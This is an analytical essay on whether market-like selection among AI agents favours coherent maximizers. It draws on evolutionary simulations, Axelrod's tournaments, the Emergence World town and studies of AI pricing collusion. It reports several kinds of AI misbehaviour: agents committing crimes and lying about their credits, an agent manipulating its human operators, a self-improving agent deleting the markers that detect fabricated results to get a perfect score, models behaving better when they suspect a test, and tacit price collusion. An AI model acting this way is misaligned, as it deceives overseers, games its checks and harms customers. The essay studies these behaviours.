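A simple case in Kolodny and Stern's paper shows why population size can affect risk-taking. Two agents compete for places in the next generation and receive them in proportion to their payoffs. One always earns 10, while the other earns 5 or 15 with equal probability. The gambler's expected share is 5/15, or 33%, when it loses and 15/25, or 60%, when it wins. That averages 47%, although both agents earn 10 on average. A win also raises the combined payoff, so it adds less to the gambler's share than a loss takes away. Among 99 agents that play safe, the gambler hardly affects the total, and its expected share is 0.9975% instead of 1%.

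The geneticist John Gillespie turned this idea into a rule in 1974. As Shpak, in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*, states it:

`effective fitness = mean − variance / N`

Suppose a safe option pays 1.00 and a gamble pays 1.05 on average with a variance of 2. Among 20 agents, the gamble's effective fitness is 1.05 − 2/20 = 0.95, so the safe type has the advantage. The two are equal among 40 agents, and among 1,000 the gamble has the advantage, with an effective fitness of 1.048. An agent that maximizes its expected payoff would always take the gamble, so selection would disfavor it in a market of 20 agents and favor it in a market of 1,000. Neither result would be strong evidence about coherence, because an agent that declines the gamble can have consistent, cautious preferences.

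Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, simulated populations of different sizes. Each agent inherits a probability `q` and gambles once in its life. It wins `1/q` with probability `q` and otherwise gets nothing, so the average payoff is always 1 and a lower `q` means more risk. If risk had no effect on selection, `q` would average 0.5 after many generations. With 100 agents, it averaged 0.69 after 950 generations, while populations of 5,000 or 10,000 showed little or no preference for caution.

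They then divided 16,384 agents into 128 groups of 128. Caution evolved again, even when half of each group moved to other groups each generation. The size of the group an agent competed in mattered, not the total population. Caution evolved only if the gamble was rare and had a large effect on an agent's success.

The exact threshold in Gillespie's rule is uncertain. Hintze and colleagues reproduced their results almost exactly by using about half the effect the rule predicts. With that correction, the gamble in the example above would break even at 20 agents instead of 40.

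Kolodny and Stern found that population size had no effect in a similar test. When agents could earn a guaranteed 10 or gamble on 5 or 15, the safe type took over in 53% to 56% of runs, whether there were 10 agents or 1,000. They attribute the disagreement with Hintze and colleagues to small differences in the simulations. One difference is that Kolodny and Stern had no mutations and continued each run until one type had taken over. In a larger population, the safe type's advantage per generation is smaller but a takeover takes longer, and these effects roughly cancel out. Hintze and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of generations and kept adding mutations, which probably hid a weak advantage.

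The rule for choosing parents can matter more than population size. When Kolodny and Stern let only the top 10% of agents reproduce, gamblers nearly always won, because about half of them had scored 15. If the top 75% reproduce, all the safe agents do, and they win. Pilgrim and colleagues choose parents from the five most profitable of their 20 agents. This might favour gambling, but their bankruptcy rule might favour caution, and the stronger effect is hard to predict without running the market.

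Selection against risk-taking weakens when each agent makes many decisions. Kolodny and Stern could no longer detect an advantage for the safe type in a population of 100 agents when each gambled ten times in its lifetime. A deployed agent that completes thousands of tasks before anyone considers replacing it should therefore face little such selection, unless one rare decision determines whether it stays in use.

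### How large is the real population?

Among millions of separately evolving agents, most of these effects would be too small to matter. But agents that run on the same weights are copies of one variant as far as the weights are concerned. A common way to count variants that differ in popularity uses each one's share `s`:

`n_eff = 1 / Σ s_i²`

Suppose five base models run 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of all agents. This is equivalent to having about 3.5 equally popular models, no matter how many agents there are.

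Small-population effects are realistic with so few competitors. In a Moran process with four models, a 5% advantage raises a newcomer's chance of taking over from 25% to only 26.9%. In Duffy and colleagues' contest with four players, the survival investment is a third higher than the profit-maximizing one, so rivalry between a few model makers could reward hurting competitors. However, companies don't replace models at random. Developers test many candidates before release, so a better model has more chances to be selected than it does in the Moran process.

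Models from different companies may also resemble one another. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points to overlapping training data, near-identical architectures and shared training recipes. Developers also use distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs and can inherit its flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that shared a provider or an architecture made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even after accounting for shared providers and architectures. For this reason, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate a group's diversity.

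*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because events that nobody could have foreseen make all forecasters wrong in the same direction. Three people who correctly give every flip of a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have perfectly correlated errors, even if they have nothing else in common.

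Copies of one model are even more alike, at least when they do the same task. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) finds an average error correlation of 0.68 between agents that run on the same model, which makes ten such agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The difference is within the margin of error, so the extra nine agents did not measurably improve accuracy.

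Correlated errors reduce the number of independent trials each variant gets, though not the number of variants that selection can choose between. They also change what Gillespie's rule implies, because the rule assumes that agents' outcomes are independent. If all copies of a model win or lose together, adding copies doesn't make a gamble safe, just as one flood wipes out a lineage of animals that all nest in the valley, however many there are.

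*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models this kind of shared risk. A single agent needs $2,245 of capital to cover all but the worst 1% of outcomes. If 256 agents are independent, their losses partly offset one another and each needs $153. If all 256 share one base model, each needs $782. By this measure, sharing a base model makes each agent about five times as risky as it would be in an independent fleet, but still less risky than an agent operating alone.

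Most of this evidence describes models at one moment. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) notes that research on shared models' errors has used static, one-shot settings, so it can't show whether competition would make agents more or less alike. A market could reward agents for being different, since a seller with an unusual product has fewer direct rivals. But *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that language models are very good at converging on the same choice and comparatively poor at staying different when variety is valuable.

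Prompts and software vary far more than weights, but their population may be divided into many small groups. A firm that tests five prompts and keeps the best is selecting from a population of five, even if a million other firms do the same. In Hintze and colleagues' simulations, movement between groups didn't remove the effect of small groups, so borrowing prompts between firms might not remove it either. A public marketplace where buyers compare thousands of agents would be closer to one large population.

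If agents ever copied themselves without human control, population size could matter in another way. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models agents that become more capable by working together. When collaboration is strong enough, a population below a threshold size shrinks and a larger one grows, even though each agent is equally capable in both cases. A simulation that started below the threshold would show the agents dying out, and repeating it at the same size would not reveal that a larger group of the same agents could spread.

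## How far does the designer's closed environment decide the outcome?

In a closed environment, the designer decides in advance what agents can do, whom they meet, how outcomes are scored and how agents are eliminated. These choices can determine the winner even if the designer has no favourite, as the best-known computer tournament in the social sciences shows.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Fourteen programs entered. Each played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random, and the highest total score won. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats its opponent's last move, came first. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62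 entries, and tit for tat won again. Many readers concluded that it was a good strategy in general.

In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015), Rapoport, Seale and Colman reanalysed data from Axelrod's first tournament and concluded that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for success and the exact payoffs. In a hypothetical tournament with Axelrod's rules and only three programs, a small change is enough to produce a different winner.

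| Tournament | Tit for tat | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 1,399 | **1,404** | 1,200 |
| A second tit for tat joins | **1,999** | 1,608 | 1,800 |
| One of each, but a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5 | **1,399** | 1,203 | 1,200 |

The scoring rule also affects which strategy wins. Tit for tat never defects more often than its opponent, so it can't outscore anyone in a single match. It wins tournaments on total score, by losing narrowly and drawing at high scores. If the winner were the strategy that won the most matches, the constant defector would win all three of these tournaments.

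Axelrod knew that the result depended on which programs were entered. He found that a program more forgiving than tit for tat, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second, and it finished 24th because other programs exploited its tolerance of single defections. He also recalculated the second tournament six times, each time giving more weight to a different kind of opponent. Tit for tat won five of these and came second in the other, so its victory did not depend on one particular weighting of opponents, though all six recalculations used the same pool of entries.

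In another analysis, Axelrod let each program's share of the population grow or shrink with its score. One program that exploited weak opponents had finished eighth in the tournament. It spread at first, then collapsed once those opponents had disappeared. A tournament with a fixed list of opponents would not have revealed this weakness.

Downing, the entry closest to a maximizer, estimated how its opponent would respond to each move and chose the moves with the best estimated long-run score. It came tenth out of 15 because it started by assuming that opponents didn't respond to its behaviour, so it defected early and provoked them. Axelrod calculated that it would have won by a wide margin with a more optimistic starting assumption. Changing one initial setting could therefore have reversed the tournament's apparent result on whether competition favours maximizers.

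Rules about who may enter can be just as important. In an anniversary tournament in 2004, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognized one another by their opening moves. Some then sacrificed their own scores to raise their teammates' scores, and those teammates took the top places. A company that runs thousands of agents in the same market might be able to do something similar, but a simulation in which every agent competes alone would rule that out.

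### A town where some agents turned to crime

A more recent experiment made headlines because some of its AI agents turned to violence and theft. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 locations, where ten agents live for 15 days. The agents can talk, vote on laws, publish essays and use over 120 tools. Their energy runs down constantly, and they die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which they earn by convincing the other agents that they have achieved something. The researchers ran five versions of the town with the same roles and rules. Four used a single language model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. In its post *Emergence World*, Emergence AI, the company behind the town, reports the number of crimes in one representative run of each version.

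| Model | Crimes | Survivors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, all dead within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, all dead within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The paper's own breakdown for the mixed town adds up to 237 crimes, so the exact figures should be read with caution. The differences between models are still very large.

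The table shows no link between crime and survival, although the headline of Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* implies one. One of the two peaceful towns survived, as did one of the two violent single-model towns, and the other two died out. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they didn't do what they needed to stay alive. The self-destruction refers to an agent called Mira, which cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Mira wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence", but that is little evidence of whether its preferences were consistent.

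Nobody copied the survivors, so this was not a selection experiment. The agents could vote to create new agents, and the mixed town approved one called Lux, but it never appeared. The experiment therefore shows how models behave under pressure, but not how competition would change them.

A designer can contribute a lot to behaviour that looks spontaneous. The simulation's prompts give every agent a need for influence, which it can restore by getting proposals accepted or writing good essays, but also by punching and intimidating others. The same passage states that violence is criminal. The conflict mediator is instructed to manufacture conflict, including by physical confrontation, and the intelligence specialist's instructions include "Take what you can". In the Grok town, these two agents were the first to exchange punches.

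The prompts can't fully explain the violence, because the Claude agents had the same prompts and committed no crimes. But the researchers changed only the model, so their results can't show how much of the violence came from the prompts. Running the same models with neutral roles would help separate the effect of the prompts from that of the model.

Neighbours may also affect how an agent behaves. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil says that crimes in the town tended to set off more crimes, just as hugs set off more hugs. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one, and Akkil and colleagues take this as a sign that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. One Claude agent committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town, but in the mixed town it threatened and stole from a neighbour that had twice burned down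 its home.

Some of Grok's drop could come from a change in roles, however. Grok agents filled all ten roles in their own town but only three in the mixed one, and conflict mediator wasn't among the three. Roles or chance also seem to make agents running the same model behave differently. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of the 237 crimes, while the third committed three.

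Even the ranking of the models depends on what the researchers count. The Claude town had no crimes, but it had more confirmed deception than any other town. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none.

Emergence AI says it doesn't present the findings as causal claims about the models, and Akkil and colleagues note that they used cheaper models instead of each company's best. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) note that the original town's designers chose not to enforce its rules. They also found large variation between runs with identical rules when they reconstructed the town.

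Yetman (2026), in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*, suggests that commercial models might also ignore other limits, such as limits on helping a user break the law. The town is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. An agent that punches a character in a fictional town, using a tool the designers supplied for that purpose, may behave very differently when a customer asks for help with a real crime.

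### What language models bring with them

The maze robots began with random networks, so whatever skill they ended up with had evolved during the experiment. Language models, however, were already trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma, and probably about Axelrod's tournaments, so a model given payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 may play tit for tat because it learned from textbooks that the strategy works well. If a population of such agents ended up cooperating, a researcher could easily attribute the cooperation to competition when the agents had learned it in training.

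Research from 2025 and 2026 supports this concern. Models often play a classic game differently when researchers keep the payoffs but change the story around them, and models from different companies play the same game in different styles. The source of these habits is a broader problem. James He, whose company simulates how groups of people react to news, told Shaastra that language models learn from the internet, where people treat one another differently than they do in person.

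A researcher can check for memorized play by disguising the game's payoffs. For example, multiplying each of Axelrod's payoffs by 7 and adding 2 turns 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 37, 23, 9 and 2. This doesn't affect which choice is best, so an agent that maximizes its expected points should play exactly as before. If an agent plays differently, it was probably responding to the familiar numbers, but the test can't distinguish that habit from an inconsistency in how the agent weighs payoffs.

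In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, the agents see only arithmetic problems and don't know that a market exists, so they can't imitate what they have read about competition. Imitation is a greater risk in the donor game that Vallinder and Hughes used, because it is a standard game in research on cooperation and the agents knew its rules.

Models may also notice that they are in a test. Experiments in 2025 found that leading models could often distinguish evaluations from real use, and developers have since reported that some models mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Several teams have found that models behave better when they suspect a test. Agents in the simulated town could easily notice, because the prompt tells each one that it is an AI in "Emergence World" and that there are secrets to uncover there "and beyond". Emergence AI reports that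 Mira began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects, testing whether posts on the town's billboard could change what they thought.

Selection experiments can miss differences between agents that appear only when the agents don't suspect a test. Suppose that one type of agent is always honest and another is honest only when it suspects a test. If the second type recognizes the simulation, both types behave identically and earn the same scores, so selection can't favour either one. Their shares of the population would change only through random drift, however long the run and however many agents it includes. In a real market, where the second type no longer suspects a test, selection could strongly favour one of them.

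The bias could also go the other way. An agent that thinks it is in a game may be more reckless because it believes nobody will get hurt. Some of the violence in the town could have come from models playing a character, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

### What makes a system open-ended

A simulation can be closed even if its agents find it perfectly convincing. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. They define both terms by how well the observer can predict those products. Let `L(t, T)` be the observer's expected error in predicting product `T` after seeing the first `t`.

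- **Novel:** however far ahead the observer looks, some later product is harder to predict from the same history. For every `T` after `t`, there is a later `T'` with `L(t, T') > L(t, T)`.
- **Learnable:** a longer history makes any given product easier to predict. If `t'` comes after `t` but before `T`, then `L(t', T) < L(t, T)`.

A shop that brings back the same four seasonal ranges every year isn't novel, because an observer who has seen one year can predict the rest. A screen of random static isn't learnable, because watching it longer doesn't help predict the next image. A technology industry can be both novel and learnable. Someone in 1990 would have struggled to predict the products of 2020, but someone who had followed the industry until 2019 would have found it much easier.

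A closed set of strategies can have a final best answer. For example, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that remembers only the previous round needs an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes, so there are 2⁵, or 32, such programs if they never act at random. A researcher can list them all and calculate which one scores best against any fixed set of opponents. If the opponents evolve too, the population might cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but only among the same 32 programs.

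In an economy, no designer lists in advance what will be rewarded. Companies invent products, customers develop new needs and governments write new rules, and each of these changes which strategies succeed. A fitness function whose scores change during the run captures only part of this, because the designer still chooses the set of possible scores.

The number of suppliers also affects what a test of coherence can show. Among buyers with a fixed choice for each pair of suppliers, three quarters are consistent if there are only three suppliers. With four suppliers, only 24 of the 64 possible buyers are consistent. Ten suppliers make 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible buyers, and only about one in ten million of those is consistent. Consistency is therefore stronger evidence of coherence when there are many suppliers, because with only a few it could easily be luck.

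When a new supplier arrives, a buyer that stores an answer for each pair of suppliers has no answer for pairs that include the newcomer, but a buyer that works out how much each supplier is worth can rank it immediately. In a closed environment, where the list of suppliers never changes, this ability gives the second buyer no selective advantage.

### Three attempts at open-ended evolution

Tierra was one of the first serious simulations of self-copying programs. The ecologist Thomas Ray started it with a single program of 80 instructions, and its descendants evolved roles he had not designed. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, having lost the code for copying. Some hosts became immune to them, and others evolved ways to exploit them.

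Ray's design choices still affected which programs survived. When memory filled up, Tierra deleted programs roughly in order of age, and sooner if they made errors. Ray could also choose how to divide processor time. Equal shares favor short programs, which finish copying themselves sooner, but giving longer programs proportionally more time removes that advantage. A designer can therefore push evolution in a particular direction without assigning programs a score. Tierra and similar systems have also tended to eventually settle into variations on what they had already produced.

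The Darwin Gödel Machine has a much larger space to search, because its agents can make any change to their own code that a language model can generate. It keeps agents with mediocre scores in its archive, since a poor design sometimes leads to a good one several steps later. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran it for 80 rounds, and the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which tests coding in several languages.

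The search is open-ended, but people wrote the problems and the measure of success. An agent can invent a new way to edit files, but it can't create a new kind of customer or make its rivals' products obsolete. It can also exploit the measure. In one test, researchers asked the system to stop agents from making up the results of tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect made-up results. Once agents solve every problem on a benchmark, their scores are identical, whereas in an economy new problems would keep arising.

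Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Harvard, removed the score and greatly increased the scale. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* simulates grid worlds with up to 60,000 agents at once. Each agent has a small neural network that never learns during the agent's lifetime. Agents need water, energy and biomass (the material that bodies are made of), and an agent that gathers enough can produce a copy of itself with slightly altered network weights. Agents that run out of resources die, and whatever they were carrying stays where they died.

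In one set of experiments, the world is a beach. Agents thrive in the water at first, but some wander onto land, can't find their way back and die there. These deaths gradually move most of the biomass onto the land, so food builds up there while the population in the water begins to starve. An agent that could go inland, eat and return to the water would do very well. This opportunity came from the deaths of earlier agents, and the designers didn't plan it directly.

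Whether any agents evolved to use it depended on their senses and on the size of the world. Bejjani and colleagues tested agents with and without a compass that showed which way they were facing, and ran each condition four times.

| World size | Agents at the start | With compass: inland foraging evolved | With compass: died out | Without compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 runs | 3 of 4 runs | 4 of 4 runs |
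| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Aaron Walsman, who led the research, explains that a large population is less likely to be wiped out by an early accident, so useful behaviour has more time to become established (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*). A researcher who ran only the smallest world might have concluded that inland foraging evolves about half the time and that populations usually die out anyway.

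The effects of the number of agents and the size of the world can't be separated in these experiments, because both grew in proportion. The evidence for foraging is also less uniform than the table suggests. Bejjani and colleagues counted foraging as having evolved if the free biomass on land fell by at least 10%. Biomass fell by about 14% on average in the largest world, compared with 82% in the two successful runs of the smallest world.

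The shape of the land mattered too. In worlds of 512 × 512 squares, agents with a compass evolved inland foraging in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in only three runs beside a channel and two around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that on an island or isthmus, an agent can always get back to water by walking straight east or west, while no such simple rule works on the other two maps. The designers affected the outcome by drawing the maps and deciding which agents had a compass, even though they never rewarded the agents.

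The agents also can't evolve new senses or new actions. They can only rest, move, eat, reproduce and, in some experiments, attack. In a typical run on a medium-sized beach, foragers had cleared the land by step 200,000, and the population then changed little until the run ended at step 2,000,000. Bejjani and colleagues describe their setting as open-ended, but that long stable period suggests that it isn't open-ended as Hughes and colleagues define the term. The experiments show that complex behaviour can evolve without a score, but not that new kinds of behaviour would keep appearing.

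None of the three systems tested whether agents' preferences were consistent. The inland foragers have no memory and react only to what they sense at that moment, so they can't be carrying out a long-term plan. A few rules about which way to walk when short of water or food could produce their seemingly purposeful trips.

### Would an open-ended economy favour maximizers or specialists?

The argument for maximizers is that an open-ended environment keeps creating situations nobody has prepared for. An agent that pursues a stable goal can handle a new situation by choosing whichever option best serves that goal, even when no existing rule covers it. It can also move between industries without anyone rewriting it. If new products and rules appear faster than agents can evolve separate responses to them, selection should favour agents that can evaluate unfamiliar options.

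The case for specialists is that new niches usually reward doing one thing well. Tierra's parasites succeeded because they gave up an ability that their hosts kept. New specialists also create niches for others, as parasites do for organisms that exploit them. And an agent that can handle everything may need a larger model, more tools or more time to think than a specialist would.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on how long niches last and how quickly specialists can appear. Suppose a general agent earns 7 units a round in any new niche, while a specialist earns 10, but only after 20 rounds of development. The specialist earns more in total only if the niche lasts longer than about 67 rounds. If someone can produce a specialist in two rounds by rewriting a prompt, the niche needs to last only seven rounds. AI agents are likely to bring both rapid change, which favours the generalist,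 and easy copying and editing, which favour the specialist.

Specialists and generalists can also win at different levels. If a thousand companies ran a thousand specialized agents on the same general-purpose model, specialists would have won among prompts and a generalist among models.

Neither outcome would settle the question about coherence, because whether an agent is a generalist or a specialist doesn't determine whether it is consistent or shard-like. Open-endedness plausibly rewards the ability to judge new options sensibly, which is only part of what makes a coherent maximizer. An agent could judge each new product well and still rank delivery speed above price in one context and below it in another. To find out whether openness makes agents more consistent, researchers would have to keep adding new options during a run and compare the survivors with those from a closed version of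 the same world.

### Testing in many environments

One remedy for a designer's influence is to stop relying on one environment. Researchers can write down the features that might matter, such as payoffs, opponents, tasks, removal rules and instructions, and draw a new combination at random for each run. This is usually a better use of computing power than repeating the same run. If an effect varies between environments with a standard deviation `a`, and between runs of the same environment with a standard deviation `b`, the standard error of the average over `E` environments with `R` runs each is:

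`SE = √(a²/E + b²/(E × R))`

Suppose selection's effect on a coherence score has a standard deviation of 20 points between environments and 10 points between runs in the same environment. With 100 runs, two environments with 50 runs each give a standard error of 14.2 points, while fifty environments with two runs each give 3.0. More runs of the same two environments would barely help, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only two environments.

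Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) applied this approach to Axelrod's question in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. They ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments with different entrants and conditions, and no single strategy did well in all of them. Some of Axelrod's advice held up, such as not being the first to defect, but winners also tended to be a little envious and to adapt to their environment, which tit for tat doesn't do. Running many tournaments let the researchers identify what winners tend to have in common, which is more reliable than generalizing from one winner.

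However, an average can hide a reversal. Pilgrim and colleagues' two payment rules changed accuracy in opposite directions, so an average over both markets would describe neither. Researchers should report how often an effect changes sign and which features predict the change.

Random sampling also provides no evidence about environments with features that nobody thought to include. If selection made agents more coherent in all 50 of 50 random environments, the researchers could be 95% confident that it would do so in at least 94% of environments drawn the same way. But if all the environments they drew from had fixed products, that estimate wouldn't apply to a market where agents invent new ones.

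Sampling many environments does not remove a flaw that they all share. If the same language model runs every agent, its tendencies will affect every result, and if it can identify one simulated market as a test, it can probably identify the others. Researchers can vary the models and disguise the tests, but to predict an average effect they still need to know how common each kind of environment is in the real economy.

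## Have results from simulated competition held up in real markets?

In at least one case, simulated and real markets have moved in the same direction. Learning programs in a simulated market came to charge more than the competitive price, and margins at German petrol stations rose where two local rivals both adopted pricing software. Simulated and real shops are harder to compare because they also differed in their customers and models. Nearly all of this evidence is about how agents learn or behave, rather than which agents survive and get copied.

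### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry `Q(s, p)` is the estimated long-run value of charging price `p` in situation `s`, for example after every firm has charged a high price. After each period, a program updates the entry it just used:

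`Q_new(s, p) = Q(s, p) + α × (π + δ × max Q(s′) − Q(s, p))`

Here `π` is the profit the program just earned, `max Q(s′)` is the highest estimate available in the next situation, `δ` is the weight on the future and `α` is the learning rate. Homma and Takezawa's gamblers learned in a similar way, but their rule had no term for future payoffs. A pricing program needs one because a price cut today may provoke rivals tomorrow.

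The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. If one cut its price, a period of low prices followed, and then prices gradually rose again. The profits in a four-firm version of the same market, used in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), show why such punishment works. Each firm earns 0.08 per period if all charge the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 if all charge the monopoly price of 2.05. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. But if everyone then charges the competitive price for two periods, the firm earns 0.12 less in each than it would at the monopoly price, which more than cancels the gain.

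Critics doubted that this would happen outside the laboratory. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that such programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. A program that needs 500,000 periods to learn, and changes its price once an hour, would take 57 years. In the basic simulated market, costs and demand stay the same, and every rival is the same kind of program. A real seller's costs, customers and competitors would change many times in 57 years, so much of what the program had learned would be out of date.

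A second group of critics questioned whether the programs had learned to collude at all. Lee's review of the debate cites Abada and Lambin and den Boer and colleagues, who found that programs can end up with high prices because they explore too little. A program that stops trying low prices early may never learn that they are profitable. Asker and colleagues found that the result also depends on whether a program learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. The designer's choice of learning rule can therefore determine whether prices end up competitive, so the simulation predicts a real market only if firms there use similar software.

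### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on margins. They had no record of which stations had adopted it, so they looked for stations whose pricing patterns had changed abruptly. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

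Stations that adopted the software might differ from others in ways that affect margins, for example if a manager bought it because business was already improving. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to predict adoption at each station, because a headquarters is unlikely to base a brand-wide decision on one station's local conditions.

A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues gives these estimates:

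| Local market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| No local rival | No increase |
| At least one local rival | +9% on average |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

The stations without rivals serve roughly as a neutral control. If the software raised margins just by forecasting demand better, these stations would probably have gained too. Margins rose only when both rivals adopted the software, which also fits the simulations, where high prices depend on how each program responds to the other.

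The German study's results match the simulation's only in direction. Calvano and colleagues could inspect their programs and watch them punish a price cut, whereas the German study observed prices and inferred that software was in use. The stations' programs may not have used Q-learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) also discusses hub-and-spoke collusion, in which the firms that adopt the software are the spokes and their common supplier is presumably the hub. Margins could then rise without any program learning to punish price cuts. The 28% figure also can't be compared with the simulation's price levels, because nobody knows exactly what margins would be under perfect competition or monopoly on a given street.

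Lee describes other field studies that also link pricing software to higher prices. Brown and MacKay found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others, and Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon that fit tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay's result differs from the German one, where a single adopter made no measurable difference, so pricing software probably raises prices in several ways that depend on different conditions.

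An early study could easily have missed the effect found in Germany. If stations adopt the software independently of their neighbours, then at 30% adoption both stations have it in only 9% of two-station markets, and the average margin across all two-station markets rises by about 2.5%. At 90% adoption, both have it in 81% of these markets, and the average margin rises by about 23%.

It is unclear whether selection would spread such software. When only one station adopted it, the market's total margin did not change, though the adopter may have gained at its neighbour's expense. If the adopter gained nothing, selection among individual stations would not favour the software at first, even though both stations would profit once both had it. A brand that installs it at all its stations at once avoids this obstacle.

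### Language models that set prices

The objection about slow learning doesn't hold for language models. Lee describes how Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents into the two-firm market that Calvano and colleagues used, told them to maximize long-run profit, and let them see recent prices and their own short notes. Within 300 periods, the agents were charging above the competitive price. At one price change an hour, 300 periods would take less than two weeks. The agents' notes mentioned concern about price wars. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how high prices went.

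Lee then asked what happens when competing sellers use different companies' models. Four firms priced for 200 periods, running Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek in various combinations, with 20 runs of each combination. The measure of collusion is:

`Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)`

On this measure of extra profit, 0 means that firms earn no more than under competition, and 1 means that they earn as much as a monopoly would. Markets in which all four firms ran Claude reached 0.79, those with Gemini 0.72 and those with DeepSeek 0.24. GPT markets had no extra profit because their prices drifted above the monopoly price and too many customers bought nothing. These were each developer's cheapest models, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, so more capable versions could rank differently.

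Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Adding Gemini tended to raise it because Gemini opened with the highest prices, while adding Claude tended to lower it because Claude opened lower and followed rivals' price cuts. Two GPT firms were enough to keep any market from settling.

In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did more than the others to keep prices high, but its rivals priced a few cents below it and took its customers. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts.

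Lee didn't test selection, but these results suggest what it might do. Suppose owners repeatedly replace the model that earns least with the one that earns most. If the models rank in the same order in every mixture, owners would drop GPT first, then Gemini, then Claude, until all four firms run DeepSeek. Each firm would then earn about 0.11 per period, compared with 0.18 if all four ran Claude. Each switch would look sensible to the owner making it, but the owners together would end up poorer, as in Schaffer's market, where firms survive by hurting rivals. Customers would benefit. A researcher who compared only single-model markets could have predicted that Claude would win, because all-Claude markets are the most profitable.

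The evidence from petrol stations can't confirm any of this, because their software was already on sale in 2017. Even a new field study of language models would have to record which model each seller used. Two towns with equally widespread adoption could have very different prices if rivals in one all buy from the same supplier and rivals in the other buy from different ones.

Telling agents not to collude may not stop them. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written prohibition on collusion with an external system of enforcement, in a simulated market where agents choose quantities. Only the enforcement reduced collusion. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, found that small changes in wording could shift prices, although they studied different models and markets.

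### A simulated vending machine and real ones

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has run both simulated and real shops. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version of the company's simulation, in which an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Each model's score is its average over five runs. Epoch AI says the test measures whether an agent can "stay coherent", which here means something like staying on task over many millions of tokens. An agent with circular preferences could also do that, as long as those preferences didn't interfere with running the machine.

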